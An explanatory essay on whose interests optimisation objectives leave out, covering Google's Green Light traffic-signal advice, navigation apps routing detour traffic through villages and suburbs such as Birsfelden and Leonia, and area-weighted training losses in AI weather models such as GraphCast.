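*A Machine Learning Method for Predicting Traffic Signal Timing* (2023) notes that hundreds of local agencies run the more than 320,000 traffic lights in the United States, which makes it hard for anyone else to collect the timings. Google infers the timings from how people drive. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the model identifies a junction wherever cars repeatedly slow down and stop, then calculates when the lights change.

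As a simplified example, suppose phones show queues starting to move at 12, 102 and 282 seconds past the hour. The gaps are 90 and 180 seconds, which fits a 90-second cycle with a green that starts 12 seconds in. Shorter cycles such as 45 seconds would fit too, until more traces rule them out. Pooling traces from many days helps. But according to the team's research abstracts, listed on Google Research's *Green Light* page, lights often start their daily plan at an arbitrary moment, so the program has to estimate each day's starting time before it can line the traces up.

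Google also infers how the green time is divided between directions, whether neighbouring lights are coordinated, and whether detectors alter the timing. It then looks for improvements, such as moving a few seconds of green from one road to another, shortening the cycle, or changing the offset (the time lag between the greens at neighbouring junctions). Haddad, Tur and colleagues (2024) describe the method for two neighbouring junctions in *Quantitative Approach for Coordination, at Scale, of Signalized Intersection Pairs*. They give both junctions the same cycle length, estimate vehicle travel times and emissions under different offsets, and choose the offset that minimises both. They tested the method on real lights in Jakarta.

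City engineers see the recommendations on a dashboard and accept or reject each one. Google says a change takes as little as five minutes to make. A few weeks after a change, Google reports how many stops drivers have avoided and uses a model to estimate the effect on emissions.

Some of these changes take time from one group of drivers and give it to another. A Seattle engineer told CBS News that the city had moved four seconds of green from a north-south street to an east-west one at a particular time of day. In Quebec City, Google suggested cutting the lag between two sets of lights by 15 seconds. Black (2025), in *Quebec first city in Canada to use AI tech*, reports that this made travel smoother for northbound drivers, who are the majority there. The new timing may not suit southbound drivers.

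### From 12 cities to Vancouver

Project Green Light covered 70 junctions in 12 cities when Google announced it in October 2023, according to *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023). Boston joined in 2024 with four changes. By May 2025 the city had retimed or coordinated 114 junctions in 20 neighbourhoods, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*.

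Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that runs until the end of 2027. According to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), the city pays nothing, can leave with 60 days' notice, and decides whether to make each change Google recommends. It chose Google without competitive bidding because the service depends on Google's own map data. The city does not give Google its timing plans, so Google has to infer them from traffic.

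The number of cities now using Green Light is unclear. Daily Hive counted about 20 participants in the summer of 2026, while Google Research describes the service as "available in over 100 cities". The larger number may include cities that have access to recommendations but have not acted on them. Google's traffic figures do not help much. Google now claims benefits for up to 47 million car rides a month, but its *Project Green Light* gave a figure of over 55 million vehicles in 2025, when there were fewer cities.

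### Up to 30% fewer stops, compared with what?

Google reports up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. The figure for stops comes from its own comparison of traffic before and after changes that cities made in 2022 and 2023. Google calculated the emissions with a US Department of Energy model rather than measuring them, and used a single type of fuel-burning vehicle to represent all traffic. Matias adds that the data come from coordinated junctions, so a junction where the city only moves a few seconds of green time from one road to another might gain less.

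The City of Boston left out these qualifications in its first announcement and presented a modelled maximum as an observed average. It wrote that cities using Green Light had experienced an average emissions reduction of 10%.

Boston commissioned an outside evaluation from INRIX, a traffic data company. In the second phase of the pilot, delay at the newly retimed junctions fell by 13.5% on average, and unnecessary stops by 20%. At Beacham Street and Maffa Way, which had one of the best results, delay fell by 24% and stops by 34%. This is good evidence that drivers gain, though by less than the headline suggests.

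The figures for Rio de Janeiro are harder to believe. ESG News' *Google Expands AI Mobility Tools Across Brazil, Cutting Fuel Use and Emissions* gives estimates of 9% fewer unnecessary stops and 15% less fuel at key junctions. Google attributes about half of the emissions at junctions to stopping and starting, so 9% fewer stops should save only about 4.5% of the fuel. Less idling could also save fuel, but to reach 15% it would have to save more than twice as much as the avoided stops.

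All these comparisons use the city's previous timings as the baseline. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that his similar tool cut stops by as much as 30% in Birmingham, Michigan, but he puts little weight on the number. The town's lights ran on fixed timings based on old car counts, so there was a lot to improve. Most of Google's 70 early junctions also lacked adaptive control such as SCOOT or SCATS. It is therefore unclear from the results whether Green Light does better than an adaptive system or an engineer retiming the same lights by hand. Boston retimed 81 signals by traditional methods in one financial year, which could have made a useful comparison.

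For a city with outdated timings, though, this baseline is the relevant one. Only 4 to 5% of American traffic lights are adaptive, and the most common adaptive systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction. Manual traffic counts are slow and expensive too. The Google team studied engineers' changes to cycle length across ten cities with over 9,900 junctions and found that many increased delay. Some of those changes may have been meant to help people outside cars, but a free second opinion is clearly useful. In Boston, the project has also helped engineers check that detectors and cables work.

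### Stops as an objective

Scientific American reported that Green Light had so far optimised only the number of stops by private vehicles. Google's product manager said that the team had deliberately chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, bike lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. This was sensible, because counting only cars does less harm where nearly everyone travels by car. But this choice of junctions makes the test results a poor guide to places where many people walk, cycle or use public transport.

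Green Light has since been used in a wider range of places. Boston has changed lights in Downtown, Back Bay and Fenway, and one of its earliest changes was at Huntington Avenue and Opera Place, where trams run down the middle of the road. There is much less sign of a change in whose interests are considered. Haddad and colleagues minimise travel times and emissions, which is a broader aim than reducing stops, but both are still measured for vehicles. Google tells cities how many stops drivers have been saved, and Boston has published results for delay, stops and fuel.

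Google disputes that only drivers benefit. Google Research states that the plans improve traffic for buses and "all other users of the road". A company spokesperson argued in Global News' *Quebec City using artificial intelligence to manage traffic, reduce congestion* that buses move more smoothly when cars do. This is true of buses that share the cars' green light, but not of a bus on the side road or someone waiting to cross.

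The hypothetical junction used earlier to compare objectives, where buses use only the side road, shows how large the difference can be. With the same traffic and the same 90-second cycle, the number of vehicle stops per hour is

S = 10r₁ + 4r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the red times in seconds for the main road and the side road. The two always add up to 100. Moving a second of green from the side road to the main road therefore saves six stops an hour, however long the side road already waits. Total delay is different, because it grows with the square of the red time, and each further second of red costs the side road more than the last. If the objective counts only stops, it is always worth taking more green from the side road until a constraint prevents it.

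Suppose the city has timed these lights to minimize person delay. A program that counts only stops would recommend cutting the side road's green to 20 seconds, which is still a third more than its traffic needs.

| | Least person delay | Fewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Green, main / side (s) | 34.2 / 45.8 | 60 / 20 |
| Vehicle stops per hour | 735 | 580 |
| Average wait per vehicle (s) | 21.6 | 15.9 |
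| Average wait per person in a vehicle (s) | 18.0 | 22.9 |
| Wait to cross the main road on foot (s) | 10.9 | 27.2 |
| Wait to cross the side road on foot (s) | 17.3 | 5.0 |

Stops fall by 21% and vehicle delay by about a quarter, so both of the measures that Boston reported improve. But the average person in a vehicle waits almost five seconds longer, because the buses use the side road. Crossing the main road on foot also takes two and a half times as long.

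### When engineers refuse

Greater Manchester's engineers turned down advice because their signal timings had other purposes. Transport for Greater Manchester runs about 2,400 traffic lights. It explained in Road Safety GB's *Our aim is to make the network run as efficiently and sustainably* (2023) that many of the lights give priority to buses or pedestrians, or discourage drivers from using residential streets as short cuts. Place North West's *TfGM looks to traffic tech to boost late buses* reports that late buses given priority on the city's busiest bus route saved an average of 31 seconds per junction.

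A long red light on the way into a residential street is meant to make drivers stop. In phone traces, it looks much like one whose timing nobody has updated for ten years. Google can infer how long the red lasts, but the traces don't record why an engineer set it.

One junction where Manchester did adopt the advice improved by an average of 9% in the morning peak and 18% in the afternoon. Manchester's analysis manager also said Green Light had found opportunities the engineers could not previously see.

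Seattle accepted one recommendation but later reversed it because the change "did not result in a net benefit", a spokesperson told Scientific American. The Seattle Department of Transportation writes in *We’re reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* that engineers monitor the effects of changes and can undo them.

These refusals are strong evidence in Google's favour because they show that cities can say no. A controller like Flowtack acts on its objective every second, whereas a person has to approve each of Green Light's changes. But this protection depends on that person knowing why the signals are timed as they are. A small town with no traffic engineer might not know that a long red was meant to slow traffic near a school.

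Engineers also cannot approve a change that nobody has suggested, and a program that looks for avoidable car stops would not recommend a change at a junction where cars flow freely but pedestrians wait 80 seconds. The reports encourage cities to keep reducing car stops. Green Light's programme manager told Marini that figures such as stops saved would be "a real incentive" to retime more junctions.

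### Missing from the data, or from the objective

Green Light's traces come from phones, so they miss some people, and a road whose drivers rarely use Google Maps could appear to have less traffic than it does. In the example above, suppose the app records one in ten drivers on the side road but only one in thirty on the main road. If the program treats the traces as a fair sample, it would estimate the main road's 10 stops per second of red as only 3.3, relative to the side road's 4. It would then move green time to the side road, which would increase the total number of stops. Reviewers can find this fault by comparing the traces with a roadside count, and the program can correct it by scaling up the main road's numbers.

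Better data would not help people whom the objective leaves out. Seattle has separately tested cameras that detect pedestrians and cyclists so that traffic lights can respond to them, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *FY17 Seattle MICMA Final Report*. If the city gave the same information to a program that minimises car stops, the program could predict more accurately when people crossing would hold up cars, but its objective would still not reward shorter waits for pedestrians and cyclists.

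One can tell the two faults apart by asking whether the program, if its data were complete, would count the missing people's waiting as something to reduce. If so, the fault was in the data. Otherwise, someone has to change the objective or add a constraint.

People can also benefit from a system that collects no data about them. In May 2021 TfL, London's transport authority, installed new pedestrian signals at 18 crossings. The signals respond to vehicles, as Green Light does, but stay green for pedestrians until a detector registers an approaching vehicle. The average crossing was green for pedestrians for an extra 56 minutes a day, which saved them a total of 1.3 hours.

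Bus passengers' phones may well produce traces, but a count of vehicle stops, like vehicle delay, ignores how many people are on board. Daily Hive reported that William Azaroff, a candidate for mayor of Vancouver in 2026, proposed favouring the traffic movements that carry the most people. That would require passenger counts as well as a new objective.

### Do fewer stops mean lower emissions?

Fewer stops at a junction could plausibly reduce emissions, because accelerating and idling both burn fuel. Less idling can also mean cleaner air for people who live or walk nearby, although the objective does not count them. But retiming signals does not always work. In an older study for the North Carolina Department of Transportation, researchers measured emissions from cars on the road before and after signal changes on two corridors. On the first, neither traffic flow nor emissions changed significantly,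 although emissions were substantially lower in free-flowing traffic than in congestion.

Easier driving can also lead people to drive more, which transport researchers call induced demand. Rhode (2020) notes that signal control that improves travel times generally attracts more traffic, which can reduce or even reverse the emissions saving in the long run. Jäger (2021), in *Green Wave*, raises the same concern about coordinated green lights. Google's spokesperson told Global News that better flow would "not necessarily" draw people to cars, and that smoother bus journeys encourage public transport.

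If emissions per car at a junction fall by 10%, traffic there has to grow by 11% to bring total emissions there back to the old level. However, a smaller increase in traffic can cancel the saving if it comes from new car trips, because these cause emissions along their whole length. If the retimed junctions account for a tenth of a typical trip's emissions, the saving is 1% of the trip's emissions, and about 1% more trips of the same length would cancel it. Drivers who only switch from another street do not count towards that 1%, unless their new route is longer.

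Retiming a hundred junctions on the main routes into a city might lead people to drive more, though saving a few seconds at one junction is unlikely to. Google hopes to reach tens of thousands of junctions worldwide. It estimates emissions savings from better traffic flow at the retimed junctions, so its estimates cannot fully count the emissions from trips that people would not otherwise have made by car.

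Even without induced traffic, the savings are modest. Scientific American cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that congestion causes about 2% of US transport emissions. The City of Boston estimates that each recommendation saves nearly 4,000 gallons of fuel a year, or about 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the fuel is petrol. If all 114 junctions saved that much, the total would be about 4,000 tonnes a year. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* credits nine of the company's products, including Green Light, with helping to avoid an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, about 10,000 times as much.

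## Navigation apps: time saved by drivers, traffic received by residents

Green Light's advice goes to city engineers, who can reject it. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which Google also owns, advise drivers directly, and the people who live along the suggested route have no say.

A navigation app predicts how long each stretch of road will take when the driver reaches it, adds up these times along the possible routes, and suggests the quickest. The objective is that driver's travel time and doesn't include effects on anyone else. If a motorway jam makes the route past a primary school two minutes quicker, the app suggests that route.

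*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how a navigation app that gives many drivers the same advice brings them into conflict with residents, parents, lorry drivers and local authorities. Even when every prediction is correct, residents can get noise and polluted air, queues can block the way to a hospital, and the local authority may have to pay to repair roads not built for through traffic.

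### How the quickest route can slow everyone

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour are heading for the same bridge. The main road takes 20 minutes if everyone stays on it. A residential street leaves the main road before the queue and rejoins it just ahead of the bridge. The street takes 15 minutes when empty, plus 2 minutes for every 100 cars that use it. Cars leaving the street also merge into the queue, and every 100 of them add a minute to the trip for drivers who stay on the main road.

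| Cars using the street | Time on main road (min) | Time by the street (min) | Total for all drivers (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 333 |
| 200 | 22 | 19 | 357 |
| 500 | 25 | 25 | 417 |

If 200 drivers have the app, all of them take the street. Compared with everyone staying on the main road, they arrive a minute sooner and the other 800 arrive two minutes later. If all 1,000 drivers have the app, cars keep leaving the main road until both routes take 25 minutes and no driver can save time by switching back. Everyone then loses five minutes, and 500 cars an hour pass people's homes.

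The app does not account for the delay each driver causes to others. The first driver to leave the main road saves five minutes but delays the other 999 by about ten minutes in total, or 0.6 seconds each.

Sending some cars down the residential street could shorten the average journey if the street bypasses the bottleneck. Its residents would get the extra traffic whether or not it does.

### Villages below the Gotthard

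Some of the most recent evidence comes from Switzerland, where the A2 motorway crosses the Alps through the Gotthard road tunnel. For safety, the authorities admit at most 1,000 vehicle units an hour in each direction, and a lorry counts as three units. Southbound queues form on more than 100 days a year, according to the Swiss federal government's report *Ausweichverkehr entlang der Nord-Süd-Achsen im Alpenraum* (Bundesrat, 2024). In the narrowest part of the valley, the only way round the queue is a cantonal road through village centres.

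Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas (2026), in *Who Breathes the Detour?*, write that when the motorway backs up, navigation systems send drivers down this road, where they block buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. In February 2023, the cantonal government received a petition for protection signed by more than 3,000 people.

Zeiter and colleagues simulated traffic in six villages, the exhaust it produces, how the exhaust spreads, and how much reaches each resident's home. They compared a very busy Saturday in July 2024 with a quiet Wednesday that November. They measured exposure by adding up air quality indices for three pollutants and subtracting the background level.

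On the busy day, Wassen had by far the highest exposure to traffic pollution per resident, followed by Silenen and Gurtnellen. On the quiet day, Schattdorf had the highest, at about twice Wassen's level. Detour traffic therefore seems to affect villages most where it passes close to homes. The simulation leaves out wind, and Zeiter and colleagues had no local measurements for setting how fast exhaust spreads, so the ranking of villages is more useful than the exact figures. Background pollution made up most of the total index everywhere.

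Rerouting does not always increase residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide. In the simulation, levels at people's homes fell when some vehicles could switch to a faster route within Schattdorf, which has several parallel streets. This result comes from one run and covers one hour of the evening.

### Fifteen minutes in Birsfelden

Birsfelden, on the edge of Basel, has tried for ten years to keep detour traffic out. A ruling by the government of the canton of Basel-Landschaft, *Auszug aus dem Protokoll des Regierungsrats des Kantons Basel-Landschaft vom 28.4.2026* (2026), contains traffic counts and a history of these efforts.

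In 2013, traffic engineers found that more than half of the through traffic in the evening peak hour was driving through a residential neighbourhood, because that route was at least five minutes quicker. Queues on the main street had grown even though it carried somewhat less traffic than before. The engineers suspected that cars leaving the neighbourhood were reducing the capacity of a junction on the main street, much as in the bridge example.

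In 2016 the municipality closed six stretches of street to through traffic towards Basel, except for permit holders, from 16:00 to 19:00 on weekdays. By 2022 traffic had fallen on one of the streets but risen on two others. Motorway jams were starting earlier, and the busiest time in the neighbourhoods had moved outside the hours of the ban.

Since 1 September 2025 the ban has applied day and night, and cameras enforce it by reading number plates. Drivers may pass if they stay in the area for at least 15 minutes, or if they leave the way they came. Residents' cars are on a list of exempt vehicles. The municipality chose 15 minutes so that no driver would find it worthwhile to park and wait, but most customers of local shops would stay long enough to avoid a fine.

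Two months later, traffic had fallen on five of the six stretches, with an average reduction of 21%. According to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Anzeigen und Bußgelder* (2026), the municipality puts the reduction after about three months at 13% to 38%.

The number of fines also suggests that drivers changed their habits. Kohlmaier's *Passage control in Birsfelden could be overturned* (2025) reports that the municipality had issued about 28,000 fines by 10 December 2025, or roughly 280 a day. In the first half of 2026, the cameras recorded an average of 45 violations a day, according to Volksstimme's *Bussen bringen rund 3 Millionen Franken* (2026). By the end of July, drivers had paid 2.94 million francs, six times the 490,000 francs the municipality had approved for the system. This income would give Birsfelden a reason to keep the cameras even if they did little for residents, though the traffic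 counts suggest that they do help.

The ban's effect outside Birsfelden is less clear. The ruling concerns a man from Basel who belongs to a garden club in Birsfelden and lost his permit under the new rules. He argued that the ban had only moved the traffic elsewhere, for instance to Birsstrasse in Basel. The canton did not check this with traffic counts. It agreed with the municipality that the ban was meant to relieve Birsfelden's own neighbourhoods, not to prevent congestion in the whole region, and by that aim the ban works even if all the traffic has moved to other neighbourhoods.

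The canton rejected his appeal and found the ban proportionate. But *Birsfelden*, Kanton Basel-Landschaft's press release on the ruling, says the criminal courts still have to decide whether the cameras meet the legal requirements for issuing fines.

### How much of this traffic comes from apps

The Swiss evidence shows that detour traffic is a burden, but not how much of that traffic apps cause. Zeiter and colleagues took the detour traffic as given from a model based on detector counts, which don't record why a driver left the motorway. The Bundesrat attributes detours to congestion and incidents such as crashes. In Birsfelden, the canton blames motorway jams, roadworks and a general increase in traffic.

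Navigation apps spread while traffic was growing, so a before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of the apps from that of the growth. The Gotthard tunnel, for example, carried almost 7.1 million vehicles in 2024, more than twice as many as in 1981. Regular commuters in Birsfelden could also have found a five-minute shortcut without an app.

Apps probably matter more for drivers who don't know the area. The 2013 engineers counted about five incidents a month, such as crashes and football matches, that sent extra traffic through Birsfelden. The municipality had noticed such days becoming more common, especially in summer, presumably because of holiday traffic. A driver on the way to Italy is unlikely to know the back streets of a Basel suburb without an app. A provider could test this by leaving a street out of its suggested routes on randomly chosen days while the town counted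 cars.

### The people missing from the estimate

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) formally describe how a well-meaning provider can still harm people. They represent a system by its settings, θ, which for a navigation app could be the number of cars it sends through a town. U(θ) is the provider's gain, and B(θ) is the benefit to everyone the system affects. The provider does not know B, so it uses an estimate, B̂(θ).

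The provider tries to make both U and B̂ as large as possible. Usually these aims conflict at some point, which leaves a range of settings where neither can rise unless the other falls. Kulynych and colleagues assume that the provider picks the setting in this range with the highest B̂, which they call θ\*. If the provider had known the true benefit B, it would have picked another setting in the same way, θ°. They define the externality as the difference in true benefit:

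ΔB = B(θ\*) − B(θ°)

ΔB is zero if the estimate leads to an equally good choice, and negative if the error leaves people worse off. It cannot be positive, because no setting has a higher B than θ°. The assumption is very generous to the provider, since the provider's own gain matters only as a tie-breaker between settings with the same B̂. Kulynych and colleagues expect larger harms from providers that have no incentive to care about social benefit, or that profit from shifting burdens onto others.

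In a made-up example, a street through a town bypasses a bottleneck, so sending some cars there saves drivers time overall. The provider considers the effects on all drivers but not on residents. Suppose the noise, pollution and difficulty crossing the road that residents face can be expressed in hours, and that every 100 cars add 4 hours of this harm. The last column shows the result with 8 hours instead.

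| Cars sent through town per hour | Drivers' saving, B̂ (hours) | True benefit B, residents lose 4 hours per 100 cars | True benefit B, residents lose 8 hours per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 400 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| 600 | 36 | 12 | −12 |

The provider sends 600 cars, which is best for drivers. If residents lose 4 hours per 100 cars, 400 would have been best overall, and ΔB is 12 − 16 = −4 hours. If they lose 8 hours per 100 cars, 200 would have been best, and ΔB is −12 − 4 = −16 hours. Doubling the residents' loss per car makes the externality four times as large, because B is nearly flat around its peak and falls more steeply further away. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar result for small errors under certain assumptions about U and B.

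Making the app fair to its users would not help the residents. The provider could ensure that drivers from rich and poor districts save the same amount of time on average and still send 600 cars an hour through the town. A fairness check on users only compares drivers with each other, so it leaves out residents who don't use the app, which in reward design would be a scope error.

Overdorf and colleagues add that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people who are affected by its routes but do not use the app. Some effects appear only after launch, especially when several apps send their users down the same street.

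### Slowing down Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues propose "protective optimization technologies" for cases where the provider won't help. These tools let people outside a system change its behaviour by changing its inputs. For example, a town could slow traffic on its own streets until the shortcut through them is no longer quicker.

They tried this on maps of three towns that had complained about Waze: Leonia in New Jersey, Lieusaint in France and Fremont in California. Leonia, near a bridge into New York City, had briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, but the closure turned out to be illegal.

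The program represents the town as a network of junctions and road segments, each with a travel time. It assumes that Waze sends drivers through town whenever any route from one motorway ramp to the other takes less than t\*, the travel time on the motorway. The program searches for the set of segments with the smallest total length that the town would have to slow down, for example with speed bumps or stop signs, to make every route through town take at least t\*.

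| | Leonia | Lieusaint |
|---|---|---|
| Road segments in the model | 661 | 1,248 |
| Motorway speed below which Waze uses the town, no changes (mph) | 31 | 16 |
| The same, if the town can make segments take 25% longer (mph) | 26 | |
| The same, if it can make them take 75% longer (mph) | 19 | 10 |

Leonia could therefore keep Waze's drivers out during moderate congestion but not during a bad jam, because once the motorway comes to a standstill, the route through town is faster whatever the town does to its streets. Keeping drivers out also makes residents' own trips longer, and this delay was greater in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

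Kulynych and colleagues got these results from a model, using travel times estimated from street lengths, road types and Google Maps. They did not slow traffic on any real streets or count any cars. They acknowledge that the diverted drivers would probably end up in another town. Their measure of social benefit is 1 if no through traffic enters the town and 0 otherwise, so it leaves out the effect on neighbouring towns, as Birsfelden's aim does.

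Birsfelden's minimum stay discourages drivers who are only passing through, while residents can use their streets as before. It is more precise than Leonia's speed bumps, which would slow residents too.

### Why better design may not be enough

Improving Google's app may not be enough. Overdorf and colleagues, who include all four writers of *POTs*, argue that better design is necessary but insufficient. They object to describing harms as accidents caused by a designer's wrong choice of objective or poor data. The provider may have chosen the objective on purpose to serve its own interests.

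In the bridge example, everyone would be better off if all drivers followed an app that kept them on the main road. But a rival app could offer any one of them a route that is five minutes quicker, so a well-meaning provider could lose customers by keeping them on the main road. The example doesn't prove that Waze knowingly sacrifices residents, and Overdorf and colleagues rely on press reports for the claim that it disregards them.

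Even a willing provider may not know what residents need. Data tend to capture what is easy to measure, and a phone moving slowly along a street provides no information about a nearby school gate or bedroom window. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze could afford to account for the peculiarities of every street. This argument seems weaker than the one about incentives, because town officials know where the schools are and could publish a map of streets to avoid, which every provider could use at little cost.

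Some residents have tried to influence Waze by falsely reporting closures and heavy traffic. Overdorf and colleagues present this as an example of defence from outside the system. In a data review, these reports would count as errors, and removing them would make the data more accurate but send the cars back to the residents' streets. The residents could influence the route only through false reports because the objective did not include their interests.

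Kulynych and colleagues recognise that such tactics could turn into an arms race, which the people with the most knowledge and resources would win. A wealthy suburb could then push its traffic into a poorer one. Overdorf and colleagues would also like regulation, taxes and democratic control to make providers bear the costs they cause.

### Objections, and limits that bind every app

ΔB depends on a true benefit B, and people do not agree on what that is. Kulynych and colleagues write that no function can capture everything people need, and cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of maximising welfare without regard to its distribution. Judging whether 400 cars or 200 is right in the table above requires deciding how residents' peace compares with drivers' time.

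But sending 600 cars also involves a value choice, because it counts the residents' loss as zero. If the loss is above zero, 600 is too many. ΔB therefore shows the direction of a system's error better than its size.

Residents are often drivers too, and someone who complains about traffic in Birsfelden may use an app to avoid a jam in Zurich. But detours concentrate on the few streets that run beside a congested road, so the gains and losses are spread unevenly and may not cancel out for each person. Wassen's residents cannot impose similar traffic on the cities that the drivers came from. Birsfelden has made the distribution less even by letting its residents use streets that it closes to others.

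A harder objection is that public roads are for everyone. A person who pays taxes for a street can reasonably ask why only those who live on it may use it. Whether the law allows such a restriction depends on the road. Swiss municipalities may restrict traffic on their own streets to protect residents from noise and air pollution, which is why the canton accepted Birsfelden's ban. The government of another canton, Graubünden, explains in *Fraktionsauftrag SVP betreffend Sanktionierung des Ausweichverkehrs* (2026) that it cannot simply copy the ban because its detour routes are on a federal list of roads that must stay open to through traffic. Closing them would also leave some villages accessible only by motorway, for which drivers have to buy a permit.

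An app need not recommend every street that drivers have a right to use. Its provider could leave a street open to anyone who chooses it but add a penalty to it when comparing routes. In the example where residents lose 4 hours per 100 cars, a provider that maximises drivers' total saving would send 400 cars through town if it subtracted the residents' loss of 2.4 minutes per car from that saving.

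The app could also minimise drivers' total travel time instead of each driver's own. In the bridge example, it would add the ten minutes of delay that the first driver causes everyone else to the 15 minutes the street takes. The street would then count as 25 minutes, and everyone would stay on the main road. But this protects residents only by chance. Where the street bypasses the bottleneck, minimising drivers' total time sends 600 cars through town, because the total still leaves out the effects on residents.

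A public limit avoids the problem of competition because it applies to every app and to drivers without one. The Bundesrat examined more than 80 further measures for Switzerland's two main Alpine routes. It rejected a toll, partly because the Swiss constitution guarantees free use of public roads. For the Gotthard, it recommended a trial that would close most motorway exits in the valley when traffic is heavy, to keep through traffic on the motorway and leave the cantonal road for local traffic. Drivers passing through would then wait in a queue that some of them now avoid by leaving the motorway.

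For the other route, through Graubünden, the Bundesrat favours traffic lights at the motorway exits, which would let cars leave only as fast as the cantonal road can take them without disruption. This would keep buses and ambulances moving, but it would not necessarily make the villages quiet, because the lights would still allow the road to be full as long as traffic kept flowing.

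## AI weather forecasts: errors weighted by area, not by people

Engineers who train AI weather models have to decide how much an error in each place counts, and most global models weight errors by area. Traffic signal control involves a similar choice of weights, but a green light for one driver means a red light for another, while a better forecast for Lagos need not make the one for Lisbon worse. The effect of the weights on people is also harder to demonstrate for forecasts.

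### Learning from reconstructed weather

Weather instruments don't cover every place, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines past readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites with a physics-based model. The result, a reanalysis called ERA5, gives a value for every point on a regular grid, including places with no instruments.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The model predicts 227 quantities at each of 1,038,240 grid points, which are about 28 km apart at the equator. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own predictions as input to reach ten days.

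In training, a program compares forecasts of up to three days with ERA5 and adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the machine-learning term for an objective to be minimised. GraphCast's loss is

L = average of Σⱼ sⱼ · wⱼ · aᵢ · (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

where the average runs over starting dates, forecast steps and grid points. Here x̂ᵢⱼ is the forecast of quantity j at point i, and xᵢⱼ is the value in ERA5. The factor sⱼ adjusts for how much each quantity normally changes in six hours, so that temperature and pressure are comparable. The other two factors are weights, wⱼ for the quantity and aᵢ for the place.

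| Quantity | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Six variables throughout the atmosphere, such as temperature and humidity | 6.0 | 81% |
| Temperature 2 m above the ground | 1.0 | 14% |
| Wind 10 m above the ground (two components) | 0.2 | 3% |
| Pressure at sea level | 0.1 | 1% |
| Rain and snow | 0.1 | 1% |

Lam and colleagues weight the 37 levels of each of the six atmospheric variables in proportion to air pressure. The level nearest the ground, at 1,000 hectopascals (hPa), therefore counts 20 times as much as the one at 50 hPa, in the stratosphere. They tuned the weights for the surface variables to get roughly comparable performance across all the variables, not to reflect how much people care about rain or wind.

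Other designers chose different weights. *Otter Weather* (2026) gives the temperature 2 m above the surface a weight of 10. In *AICON* (2026), an operational global model, the weight rises from 1 at the top of the atmosphere to 5 at the bottom. *Scaling transformer neural networks for skillful and reliable medium-range weather forecasting* (2023) justifies weighting by pressure partly on the grounds that conditions near the surface have "the most societal impact". So some designers consider people when they weight the atmosphere vertically, but they still weight it horizontally by area.

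### Equal errors on the map, unequal errors in town

Points on a latitude-longitude grid get closer together towards the poles, and the area weight aᵢ corrects for this. If every point counted equally, the regions beyond 60° north and south would get a third of the total weight, though they cover only 13% of the Earth's surface. GraphCast's weights make every square kilometre count the same. Oceans therefore get about 71% of the weight, and a grid cell over Singapore counts as much as a cell of empty Pacific at the same latitude.

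In a made-up example, two models forecast temperature for a region where 90% of the people live on 10% of the area. Each average error is a root mean square error, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| | Share of area | Share of people | Error, model A (°C) | Error, model B (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 70% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Thinly populated land | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
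| Densely populated land | 10% | 90% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Average by area | | | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average by people | | | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Both models have the same training loss, although the average person's forecast error is almost three times as large under model B. Standard test scores would not distinguish them either, because they also weight errors by area. *TaiJi* (2026), a system that combines AI and physics-based forecasts, presents this match between training and testing as an advantage. It is an advantage if area is the right measure, but it also means that the usual scores can't show whether area was the wrong choice.

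Real models can't trade accuracy between cities and oceans this freely. With squared error, the best forecast for any place is the average of the outcomes still possible there, and multiplying that place's errors by 2 or by 100 does not change the average. A network with unlimited capacity, data and training time would therefore make the same next-step forecast under any positive weights. The weights matter only as far as a limited network has to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another. At a junction, by contrast, even the best controller has to divide a fixed 90-second cycle.

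### Why squared error smooths out storms

Squaring the error is also a choice, and it affects people in the path of extreme weather. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely, and none on the other. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong about both towns the other half, so its mean squared error averages 200. A forecast of 10 mm for both towns always has a mean squared error of 100. Training therefore favours the second forecast, even though neither town will get 10 mm and the forecast would never trigger a flood warning set at 15 mm.

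Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on longer forecasts made its predictions more accurate at long range but blurrier. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts* reports that AI models generally predict temperatures that are too low during record heat and too high during record cold. Blurring could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of record-breaking days in the training data.

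Smoothing does less damage to forecasts of where a storm will go. GraphCast predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based model at lead times from 18 hours to 4.75 days.

TaiJi uses absolute error, which keeps a few large misses from dominating training but can make rain forecasts worse. If a town has a 40% chance of 20 mm of rain and otherwise gets none, a forecast of 8 mm minimizes the expected squared error, while a forecast of zero minimizes the expected absolute error.

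Designers can instead give extremes more weight. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) tested a loss that gives very heavy rain and strong radar echoes up to three times the normal weight. The extra weight consistently improved forecasts of intense events. With equal weights, training had concentrated on weak echoes because they are far more common. Setting the weights too high made the forecasts less realistic overall.

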